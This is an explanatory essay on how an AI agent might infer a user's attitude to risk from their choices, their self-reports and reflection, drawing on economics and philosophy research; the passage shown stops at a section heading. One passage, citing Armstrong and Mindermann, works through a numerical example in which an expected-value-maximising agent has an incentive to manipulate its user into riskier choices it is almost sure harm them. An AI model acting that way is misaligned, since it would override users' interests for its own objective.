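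Currency traders who borrow heavily are an unusual group, and news may sometimes have given them good reason to revise a plan. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran experiments with coin flips. In the main one, 295 people could bet 50 cents on a fair flip. One group could bet once, while another could bet up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked. A third group could also bet up to 26 times but first had to set limits they couldn't change.

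Of the people who started betting under binding limits, 84% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains. Over two flips, for example, someone might plan to stop after a loss and bet again after a win. This gives a 50% chance of losing 50 cents, a 25% chance of breaking even and a 25% chance of winning a dollar. The average is still zero, but the plan offers a chance of a larger win with no risk of a larger loss. People without binding limits did the opposite, and were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first flip than after winning it.

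The experiment also shows how much an apparent risk attitude depends on the setting. People were at least 20 percentage points more likely to accept the first flip if they could go on to others than if it was the only one. Letting them bind themselves to a plan raised acceptance by another 13 points, which suggests that some of them expected to break a plan that wasn't binding. An AI that saw only choices about a single flip would have judged the same population much more cautious.

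Heimer and colleagues argue that cumulative prospect theory, a theory of choice, can explain both why people make a plan and why they depart from it. People give too much weight to small chances, so a plan with a small chance of a large win attracts them. Once they are losing, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so they keep taking risks. On this account, a person's underlying attitude never changes, and a lasting move to a bolder profile would misrepresent it. Another experiment by the same researchers supported judging people's welfare by their plans rather than by their later choices.

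An AI can look for this pattern by comparing what a user does after gains with what they do after losses. Recording the user's plan beforehand makes the comparison much easier. Reminding them of the plan may not be enough to make them keep to it. In another version of the experiment, most participants ignored the non-binding limits they had set.

### The platform's own influence

The service that records a user's choice may also have helped cause it. Gathergood and colleagues gave 9,140 people in the UK an imitation trading app and 50 pence each to invest over five minutes. Each later trade carried a 2% fee and prices moved unpredictably, so the best strategy was to invest once and leave the portfolio alone. Some participants used a plain version of the app, while others had one added feature, such as frequent notifications about price movements or a prize draw that gave extra chances to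 win for trading.

People with the plain app made 13.6 trades on average, 36% of them in the riskiest investments. Notifications added 1.5 trades and raised the risky share by 3.5 percentage points. The prize draw added 1.6 trades and raised the share by 2 points, although a participant's chance of winning was worth about a tenth of a penny. The notifications mentioned only medium-risk and high-risk investments, so they may have steered people towards them. The prize draw didn't favour risky investments, so its effect is harder to explain.

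None of the features made the average final portfolio riskier. An AI would have judged users who received notifications to be bolder if it looked at their trades, but not if it looked at their final holdings. Among participants aged 18 to 34, however, notifications, the prize draw and a leaderboard of successful traders each led to riskier portfolios. The experiment lasted five minutes and involved 50 pence, so it can't show how large these effects are when someone's savings are at stake.

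Because the researchers assigned the features at random, they could attribute the differences to the app. Comparing the customers of different apps is less informative. The FCA's *Playing the market* later examined real trading records from several platforms and, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*, found that apps with more such features attracted younger, lower-income users who traded more often. Those users might have traded more whichever app they used.

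An AI agent influences its users in similar ways. If the travel agent always lists the forty-minute connection first, some travellers will book it because it comes first. The agent could vary the order at random and see whether the bookings change. Without this test, it may mistake its own influence for the user's preference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and may conclude that they love the products they then buy.

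They also show that such a system can have an incentive to manipulate its user. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its user is cautious, and serving a cautious user well is worth 10. Pushing the user into bold choices would be worth 9.5 if the user is in fact still cautious, but 100 if the new choices reflect what the user really wants. The expected value of pushing is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4, which is more than 10. An agent that maximised expected value would therefore push, even though it is almost certain that doing so would leave the user worse off.

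### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is more general. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value a person places on each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those values into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

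We can't infer what a person values from their behaviour without further assumptions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, meaning a way of turning values into choices, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Collecting more data doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

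At least three strange explanations fit the traveller's bookings perfectly. The traveller may always want exactly what they book and never make a mistake. They may want nothing and book by reflex. Or they may hate short connections and always choose what they like least. All three predict the same bookings as the sensible explanation, which is that the traveller wants to arrive soon, dislikes missing flights and sometimes misjudges the odds.

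Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, the strange explanations are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. The sensible explanation is also about as simple as one in which the traveller has the opposite values and pursues the opposite of what they value.

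The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify which biases the traveller has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but call it a conjecture. Their proofs also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

A famous puzzle shows that the difficulty matters. The economist Maurice Allais presented it in 1953, and Clatterbuck and colleagues describe it as one of the first demonstrations that people don't maximise expected value, even when each outcome is valued by what it is worth to them. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

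| Option | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Write u(x) for the value someone places on x million dollars. Preferring A to B then means that 0.11 u(1) is greater than 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5). Preferring D to C means that 0.11 u(1) is less than that same sum, so no values of u can satisfy both.

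One observer might call this a mistake, while another might call it a reasonable attachment to certainty, which would make it part of the person's risk attitude. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The choices don't show which observer is right, and the person's own opinion may depend on which argument they heard last.

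### What assumptions and other evidence can do

People still constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and they often agree in these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and hope that a few modest assumptions about values and mistakes would let an AI infer the rest from enough data.

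We can safely assume that the traveller would rather catch a flight than miss it, which rules out the idea that they always choose what they like least. For the investor with 60% in stocks, the adviser could take volatility from market data and assume that the investor is roughly honest about the return they expect. Risk aversion is then the only unknown in the mean-variance rule. Sun and colleagues used a similar idea in their drone experiment when they asked participants to rate the danger.

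An observer has to assume that the user is answering honestly, because answering a question is also behaviour. An observer who assumed nothing could explain the answer in as many ways as the booking. Self-reports about beliefs, plans and constraints help because it is usually reasonable to assume that people mean roughly what they say.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She could be doing this for either of two opposite aims. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

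If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. If she were human, the observer could wait for a game in which she knows Bob's cards. A travel agent could ask the traveller why they chose a flight, or look at what they book when they have nothing scheduled at their destination.

Any program that infers a risk attitude from choices relies on assumptions about how people make mistakes, and its developer should write those assumptions down and test them. A common one is that people usually choose what is best for them and that their mistakes are random. This works for occasional mistakes but not for habits, because the program will treat a mistake that someone repeats every week as a preference.

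### Do experienced users of AI agents tolerate more risk?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve each of its actions or let it run without asking. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a study by Anthropic, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. An AI that treated automatic approval as a sign of boldness would move many users to a riskier profile as they gained experience.

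The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study, describes the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, which is a belief about how likely damage is. A user who used to think that one action in 100 would cause damage, and now thinks it is one in 1,000, can approve ten times as many actions for the same expected number of accidents, even if their tolerance for risk has not changed.

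Inertia may contribute too. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings as they got to know the product. People who were comfortable delegating from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

Fatigue is another possibility. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests for a single action but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% doesn't prove fatigue. But people who reject so many plans are willing to refuse the agent, which makes the high approval rate poor evidence of a general appetite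 for risk.

Fatigue doesn't explain everything either, because users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. This suggests that many of them had stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble, although users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs freely.

Trust combined with a change in how people supervise the agent seems the best explanation for the rise in automatic approval, and fatigue probably accounts for some of the approvals of single actions. We can explain these figures without assuming that users became more tolerant of risk. A developer could test for trust by checking whether users withdraw automatic approval after the agent makes a visible mistake, as they should if they granted it out of trust. The developer could test for fatigue by asking for approval only for important actions, since tired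 users should then start to read the requests again.

### Causes, signs and responses

An AI can check for each of these causes before it treats a user's choices as evidence of their risk attitude.

| Cause | Telltale sign | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The user's estimate of the odds is far from the true figure | Give the true odds and offer the choice again |
| Constraints or missing options | The choice is at the edge of the menu, or changes with price or deadline | Record what was available and offer the missing option |
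| Inertia | The user never made an active choice | Give the unchanged setting little weight and ask for a fresh choice |
| Misunderstanding | The user can't say what would happen if things went badly | Explain, then offer the choice again |
| Abandoned plan | The user takes more risk after losses than they planned | Show them the plan and offer a binding limit |
| The platform's influence | Choices change with notifications, rewards or the order of options | Remove or vary the feature, and discount choices made under it |
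| Trust in the agent | The user checks more closely after the agent makes a mistake | Adjust how freely the agent acts on that task and leave the general profile alone |
| Fatigue | The user approves small requests almost automatically but rejects many plans | Ask less often, and about decisions that matter |

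## When a user's words and choices really conflict, which should the AI follow?

Suppose the travel agent has ruled out the explanations unrelated to risk attitude. The traveller has made forty bookings and chosen the forty-minute connection every time, knowing that about 5% of passengers miss it. The three-hour layover cost no more, the traveller had no deadline on arrival, and the agent varied which flight it listed first. Yet whenever the agent asks, the traveller says they would rather sit in an airport for hours than risk missing a plane.

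The agent already knows what the traveller says and what they do, so more measurement won't settle which should guide the next booking. The agent could follow the choices, follow the self-report, or try to find out what the traveller would endorse after thinking about the conflict.

### Following the choices

The traveller has to live with the consequences of a booking, but not of a self-report. At a 5% risk of missing each connection, someone who has booked forty short layovers has probably missed about two planes, so this traveller knows what a missed connection is like and still books them. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives more weight to choices made after long experience than to first choices, according to Healthcare Economist's *Revealed Preferences* (2008). Following the choices also keeps the developer's opinions out of the decision, and an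 agent that overrules forty bookings needs some reason to think it knows better than the person who made them.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) turn this respect for choice into a formal rule. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Economists can then treat the first option as better for that person. The traveller has never taken the long layover when the short one was available, so the short one counts as better for them. If they had done so even once, the rule would rank neither option above the other.

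Bernheim explains that the framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice, not well-being or the aims behind a choice. So the traveller's description of themselves doesn't count against their bookings. The rule never overrules a choice, but it often doesn't settle which option is better. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge this and allow for "principled refinements", such as setting some choices aside for a good reason.

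In retirement saving, the rule would often give no answer. Laibson (2010) compares enrolment in a typical American firm's retirement plan under four procedures. After a year, about 40% of workers have joined if they have to sign up themselves, 50% if they only have to tick a box, 70% if they have to choose one way or the other, and 90% if the firm enrols them unless they object. If the workers are otherwise alike, at least half of them would be in the plan under the last procedure and outside it under the first. For those workers, neither saving nor not saving is unambiguously chosen. Someone has to judge which procedure reveals the preference that matters, because that can't be determined from the choices alone.

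### When choices are a poor guide to a person's interests

Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They name five conditions under which the two are likely to differ. Two, passive choice and marketing by third parties, resemble the inertia and platform influence that an agent should already have checked for. The others are complexity, limited personal experience, and costs and benefits that come at different times.

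A complex menu of options can change how much risk people take. Beshears and colleagues cite a comparison of American retirement plans in which savers held 3.3 percentage points less in stocks for every ten extra funds on the menu. An AI that inferred risk attitudes from these portfolios would judge people with long menus to be more cautious.

Limited experience is a problem because people learn mostly from what happens to them. A worker saves for retirement once and finds out decades later whether they took too much risk. People learn little from others' losses. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, employees lost the retirement savings they had invested in company stock, yet workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' stock.

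Timing can make the same person choose in opposite ways. Suppose someone gives anything that happens after today half the weight it would have today. They consider an investment that lowers their well-being by 4 units when they make it and raises it by 6 units one period later. If they decide well in advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and they plan to make it. When the day comes, the loss has its full weight and the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they don't make it. Their choices reveal two conflicting preferences, and an observer needs a further assumption to say which represents their interests.

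Beshears and colleagues describe one approach that still uses some of the evidence from such a person's choices. An economist estimates people's impatience and their attitude to risk together, then treats only the attitude to risk as a guide to their interests. An AI could do something similar by giving less weight to a user's last-minute changes of plan while still respecting how they trade off risk and reward when they decide in advance.

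These conditions distinguish the traveller from a saver whose words and choices also conflict. Choosing between two layovers is simple, and the traveller does it often and learns the result within a day. A saver has to choose from complicated options, rarely makes an active choice and may wait thirty years for the outcome. So the argument for following choices is much stronger for flights than for pensions, even if the mismatch is the same size.

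### Following the words

People sometimes want help because they don't act as they think they should. A person who calls themselves a careful investor but buys volatile shares every evening may be asking for an adviser who will be careful on their behalf. An AI that copied the evening purchases would repeat the habit they hoped to break. According to Healthcare Economist, Beshears and colleagues hold that self-reports reveal something about a person's goals and values and should have "some standing" in judgements of welfare.

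*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a self-driving car to drive as they do. Fifteen students drove a simulated route with merges, lane changes and turns. At a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four cars. One car replayed their own driving, one replayed another participant's, one drove aggressively, and one drove defensively. The researchers never told the students that one of the cars drove like them, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitters so that nobody would recognise their own driving by accident.

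On average, the students preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. The difference was clear in two of the four situations, a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn after a red light. In a simpler lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and they tended to prefer a bolder style than their own. One student complained that a car had left more room than they would have, but the car was replaying that student's own driving.

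The students also rated how closely each car resembled their own driving. Depending on the situation, 80% to 93% preferred the car they thought most like themselves, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which car that was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. These students' self-image was a much better guide to what they wanted from the car than their actual driving was.

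That result favours self-reports, with some reservations. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, so some may have assumed that a car they liked must drive as they do. They also chose among only four styles, in a simulator that didn't move. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic simulator with a motion system. The 32 people who completed the experiment also rated a replay of their own driving below a gentler style that moved further away from oncoming traffic. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own.

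Other studies had different results, and Haselberger and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes research in which people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving. Part of the wish for a cautious car may therefore come from distrust or discomfort at having no control, and may fade as people get used to being passengers. A developer who treated that wish as a lasting attitude to risk would give some users an overly cautious car.

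The driving results also don't apply equally to every agent. Driving a car and riding in one are different experiences, so a person can reasonably want different things from each. A traveller is a passenger on the plane whether they or an agent books it, so their bookings are already choices about the kind of trip they want someone else to carry out. A coding agent is closer to the driving case, because it does work the programmer would otherwise do. A programmer who edits live software without a backup because they trust themselves to notice a mistake may not want an agent to do the same.

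### Asking people to think again

Perhaps the agent should look for what the traveller would want if they were well informed, had time to think and made no errors of reasoning, instead of following their words or choices as they stand. Philosophers have long used such preferences, sometimes called deep preferences, in theories of well-being. The agent can't observe the traveller under these conditions, but it can show them the conflict and see what they do.

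Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried this with 596 Cornell students who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same choice appeared in several forms. For example, one version presented two gambles that unfolded in stages, and another presented the same gambles with the final probabilities already worked out. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could then change one answer, both or neither.

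Students might have revised their answers just to please the researchers, so about half the time the researchers offered a revision when the two answers already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later revised 46% of inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of consistent ones. By the end of that session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases. Circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%.

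Reflection made the students more consistent, but it's less clear whether it made them bolder or more cautious. Their revised answers leaned slightly towards the riskier options. But in a model that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to separate risk attitude from random error, the variance of the error fell by about 70% after reflection, while average risk aversion showed no systematic change. An AI therefore has to ask a user whose words and choices conflict, because it can't assume they would settle on the safer option if they thought about it.

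These students were reconciling one choice with another. The traveller's conflict is closer to the one studied in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), between general principles and particular choices. Participants first saw six rules of consistent choice, known as axioms. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time, compared with about 10% for opposite rules, such as choosing C over A in the same situation.

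The participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The researchers showed people the conflicts and let them change the choice, give up the rule, do some of both or leave everything as it was. In 47% of cases people changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule. In just over a third they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

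Among people who resolved the conflict in a single direction, therefore, more than three times as many kept the principle and changed the choice as did the reverse. Later work has weakened this as evidence for following a user's words. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time to check whether people were readier to correct a choice that broke a sensible rule than one that broke its absurd opposite. This held for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your pick. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second of these, with smaller effects.

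Bayle and colleagues found no such pattern for the independence axiom, which the usual answers to Allais's puzzle violate. They suggest people may not notice when they break a more complicated rule. It's also possible that people notice and don't mind. An AI needs to know which is true of a user, because it should explain the conflict better if the user hasn't understood it and leave the user alone if they have and don't mind.

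Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look more attractive than they were. So they left out the absurd rules and used lotteries where a person might have a reason to break a rule. In one problem, a random draw selects a column, and each lottery pays the amount shown in that column.

| Chance of the column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
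|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance, so anyone who cares only about the amounts and their probabilities should take the first. In an earlier experiment with prizes a third as large, 42% of 90 participants took the second. One possible reason is regret. If the last column comes up, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows they could have had €30.

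Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if they kept their choice and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Of the roughly half of participants they could classify, 52% broke at least one rule intentionally, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 24% never broke one. The rule that applies to the two lotteries above was the only one for which intentional violations didn't significantly outnumber mistakes.

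The two experiments used different rules, lotteries and wording, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that what people endorse on reflection depends partly on how someone presents the conflict. If the travel agent tells the traveller their bookings contradict their values, it will probably get more cautious answers than if it tells them their self-description seems out of date. Asking for reasons can also distort the result. Benjamin and colleagues cite research in which explaining one's reasoning helped with some problems, such as classroom mathematics, but led to worse decisions where feelings matter.

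### Is there a deep preference to find?

The search for deep preferences assumes that each person has consistent preferences beneath their errors, which may not be true. Without the traveller's inattention, habits and biases, there may be nothing left that determines how many minutes of waiting a missed plane is worth. The agent would then be looking for something that doesn't exist, and whatever it reported would be its developer's idea of a sensible traveller.

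The experiments give this objection some support. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a conflict and left both sides of it unchanged. Repeated reflection also didn't reduce the inconsistencies for one of Benjamin and colleagues' rules, which concerned whether a choice should depend on outcomes that could have happened but didn't. But the students who returned for a second session seemed to move towards the same preferences they had reached in the first, which would be unlikely if they were making up an answer each time.

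The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues quote, takes the more modest view that economists can talk of inner preferences without supposing that they literally exist. He describes such a preference as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to a person. On this view, the travel agent could suggest that its user dislikes the thought of missing a plane but dislikes long waits even more, and the user could accept or correct this.

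This seems the best way to use reflection. The traveller's answer deserves more weight than their earlier words or bookings because they gave it after considering both, whether or not it reveals a preference they already had. It's still a judgement made on one day, and the agent should expect some users to refuse to choose between their stated caution and their riskier choices. If a user understands the conflict and keeps both, the agent has no good reason to make them resolve it, and can keep booking short layovers for someone who calls themselves cautious.

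### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether the AI should be acting for the user in the first place. An AI that isn't morally responsible for its decisions makes them on behalf of some person or group, as their moral proxy. It could act for an individual, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for someone who controls many such systems, such as a designer or a regulator. Thoma calls the question of which one it should act for the moral proxy problem, and shows that the answer can change how much risk the AI should take.

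In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is higher at the second accident (1.5 rather than 1), but many human coordinators would send the team to the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

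A designer who programs the centre settles many such decisions at once. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average. The chance that the second policy saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%, so from the designer's position the cautious policy almost certainly saves fewer people. Thoma concludes that an AI acting for individuals should sometimes be risk averse, but one acting for a designer or regulator should be risk neutral in each decision.

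The strength of this argument depends on the odds and the number of cases. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34% chance of saving the three people, so the expected number saved is 1.02. Over 100 cases, the risky policy would then save fewer people than the cautious one about 46% of the time. Bringing that chance below 1% would take more than 25,000 cases. A designer with a few hundred rescue centres might reasonably stay cautious.

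Thoma notes that people who often face the same kind of risk, as the traveller does, may also have reason to be risk neutral about each instance. If the traveller again loses eight hours with each missed connection, the short layovers save them about 77 hours on average over forty trips. They would have to miss at least twelve of the forty connections to lose time overall, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. They may dislike the risk on each trip, as they say, and still have good reason to take it every time. This gives the agent a reason to follow the bookings that doesn't depend on guessing the traveller's true attitude.

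Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and Thoma thinks governments and companies may do best to stay neutral by letting individuals decide. She suggests that an AI acting for individuals should have personal risk settings, like the personal ethics settings others have proposed for cars. The AI should follow the user's considered judgement, which fits better with asking people to reflect than with copying their first answer or their habits.

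An AI can't be cautious and neutral in the same decision, so nobody can get the benefits of both. This conflict also complicates the common view that users and developers share responsibility for what an AI does. It seems unfair to blame designers for a higher total number of deaths if cars are cautious to suit their owners, or to blame an owner for a gamble they would never have taken if cars are neutral to suit the designers. Thoma describes these drawbacks without claiming that one answer is right in every case.

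### Limits that neither words nor choices can set

Even when a user's words and choices both favor risk, the risk may not be justified. Suppose a saver calls themselves adventurous, trades adventurously and has $100,000, of which they will need $80,000 for a house next year. The maximum loss on Charles Schwab's aggressive portfolio would leave them with $55,600, compared with $86,000 for the conservative one. Enjoying risk doesn't change how much they need for the house, so the AI has to ask about risk capacity separately.

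Possible harm to other people also limits how far the AI should follow either the user's words or their choices. A traveller who misses a plane mostly wastes their own time, but a passenger who asks their car to drive more boldly also puts pedestrians at risk. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, though many people might stay in lane to rule out killing two. The passenger is safe either way. It's hard to see why their history of choosing tight connections, or their answer to a general question about risk, should decide which strangers face the danger.

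Letting each user decide can also leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that owners of self-driving cars might each choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. A compulsory setting would then give them the outcome they all prefer but can't bring about individually. This reason for a common rule doesn't apply in the lane-changing case, where each car's decision is independent of the others.

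Developers have duties too. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an AI with a reckless attitude to risk can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability, even if it copied that attitude from its user. They also warn of "responsibility gaps", in which an AI causes harm and nobody can be held to account. A developer who knows that a user can't afford a loss, but still builds an agent that risks it, can't excuse the result by pointing to the user's questionnaire answers or trading history.

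Limits like these may seem paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with someone's choices for their own good. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on a person is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. By that standard, a rule that protects pedestrians from a passenger's preference for speed is clearly not paternalistic. But people's own savings are theirs to invest, so limits on how they do so need another defence.

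The saver who wants to buy a house has stated that goal, and a limit that protects the deposit serves it rather than the developer's idea of a good life. This defence of the limit fails if the saver has no such commitment, understands the odds and can bear the loss. Refusing to take the risk on their behalf would then be paternalistic, and the developer would need a better reason than a general dislike of volatile shares.

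### How the answer changes with the AI's role

People expect different things from different kinds of representatives. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a personal assistant works on terms the client sets or negotiates, while lawyers must also meet their profession's standards. They attribute such differences to the stakes, how voluntary the relationship is, and how it affects outsiders. The same considerations can guide an AI when a user's words and choices conflict.

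A travel agent, much like a personal assistant, handles small, frequent decisions whose results fall mainly on the user, who soon learns what they are. Choices deserve the most trust under these conditions, so the agent should keep booking the forty-minute connection on ordinary trips. The self-report still matters when past choices don't cover the situation. None of the traveller's forty bookings risked a loss comparable to missing a cruise, so if they are connecting to one that sails that evening, the agent should start from what they say about missing planes.

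A self-driving car can learn what its owner wants by asking how comfortable the last ride was. The answer is better evidence than a questionnaire or the owner's driving record, because people are better at judging a driving style by riding in it than at recognising it as their own. These ratings should affect comfort, such as how gently the car brakes, but designers and regulators should decide how much danger the car may pose to other people.

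An AI that manages retirement savings should lean more towards what the user says, especially if they made a plan calmly and with good information. The user makes few active choices and learns slowly from them, and some of those choices may be departures from a plan like those Heimer and colleagues observed among currency traders. If the user has seen their plan and their trades side by side and prefers the trades, the AI no longer has its main reason for favouring the plan. In either case, the user's capacity for loss should limit the risk.

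In an automated rescue centre, the public body that runs the service should set the attitude to risk, rather than the coordinator on duty. People's chance of rescue shouldn't depend on whether that night's coordinator is timid or bold. The coordinator's words and choices are useful mainly as a sign that the body's policy may have missed something.

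## How can the two kinds of evidence be combined into one estimate?

An agent can give more weight to a user's choices than to their words, or the reverse, and still use both. Each contains some information about the user's attitude to risk and some error, and a developer with a rough idea of how much error each contains can combine them. In the simplest case, an adviser has one answer to one question and no record of the user's behaviour.

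### Correcting a single answer

A new client tells an investment adviser that they are willing to take substantial financial risks, the highest answer on a four-point scale that starts at 1 (no financial risk). People of the same age, education, income and wealth answer 2 on average. The client may be unusually bold, or may have misread the question or answered it on an unusually cheerful day. Many such clients will include some of each, so the best estimate lies between 2 and 4.

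Truman Kelley published a formula for estimates of this kind in 1927. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, an audit of AI financial advisers, extended it to take account of a client's circumstances:

estimated attitude = predicted attitude + λ × (answer − predicted attitude)

The predicted attitude here is 2. λ is the share of the gap between the answer and the prediction that the adviser should believe, and it depends on two other numbers:

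λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

ρ is the reliability of the answer, and R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that their circumstances predict.

We can derive λ by setting the total variation in answers to 100 units. Bakshi and colleagues used an American survey that put this question to the same people in 2007 and 2009, and estimated ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21. Real differences in attitude then account for 47 units and random error for the other 53. Circumstances predict 21 units, all of them variation in attitude, because a client's circumstances can't predict random error. The other 26 units of attitude and the 53 of error make up the variation in the gap between answers and predictions. λ is attitude's share of that variation, 26/79 ≈ 0.33. The client's estimated attitude is 2 + 0.33 × (4 − 2) ≈ 2.66, much closer to the prediction of 2 than to their answer of 4.

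If the adviser knew nothing about the client's circumstances, R² would be 0 and λ would equal the reliability, 0.47, as in Kelley's original formula. An adviser who knows more about a client should react less to a surprising answer, because once circumstances have explained part of the real variation, a larger share of what remains is error.

The value of 0.33 is uncertain. A financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some people's attitudes may really have changed, in which case the survey understates the answer's reliability. A second group rated their willingness to take financial risks twice, six months apart with no crisis in between, and their answers had a correlation of 0.57. With that reliability and the same R², λ would be about 0.46 and the client's estimate would be 2.9. The four answers also don't represent evenly spaced amounts of risk. When Bakshi and colleagues treated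 them as bands on a continuous scale instead, λ was 0.40.

Kelley's estimate gives the smallest errors on average, but it can be badly wrong about one person. Suppose another client answers 1, and their circumstances predict 2.5. The formula puts them at about 2. This corrects a mistake if they ticked the wrong box, but if they don't want any financial risk, it means the adviser has overruled them because of their age and bank balance. Bakshi and colleagues point out that it is for the client to say how willing they are to take risk, while age, income and wealth affect how much risk they can take. The adviser can't tell from a single answer which has happened, so it's better to collect more answers than to give the client's answer less weight.

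### Asking more than once

The Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a growing log of bookings, works for questions too. Three questions that each have a reliability of 0.47 have a combined reliability of

3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) ≈ 0.73.

The average of three answers should also get more weight relative to the prediction than a single answer does. Averaging cuts the error from 53 units to about 17.7 but leaves the 26 units of unexplained attitude unchanged, so λ rises to 26/(26 + 17.7) ≈ 0.60. A client whose circumstances still predict 2, but who gives the boldest answer to all three questions, gets an estimate of 3.2 instead of the 2.66 that one such answer would give.

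This works only if the three questions measure the same attitude equally well and their errors are unrelated. Someone who sees the same question three times on one form will probably remember their first answer and repeat it, including any error. An agent would do better to word the questions differently, or to ask months apart and average the answers, as Bakshi and colleagues suggest for returning clients. Questions about specific products are a poor substitute, because a person may dislike government bonds for reasons unrelated to risk.

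### Adding the choices

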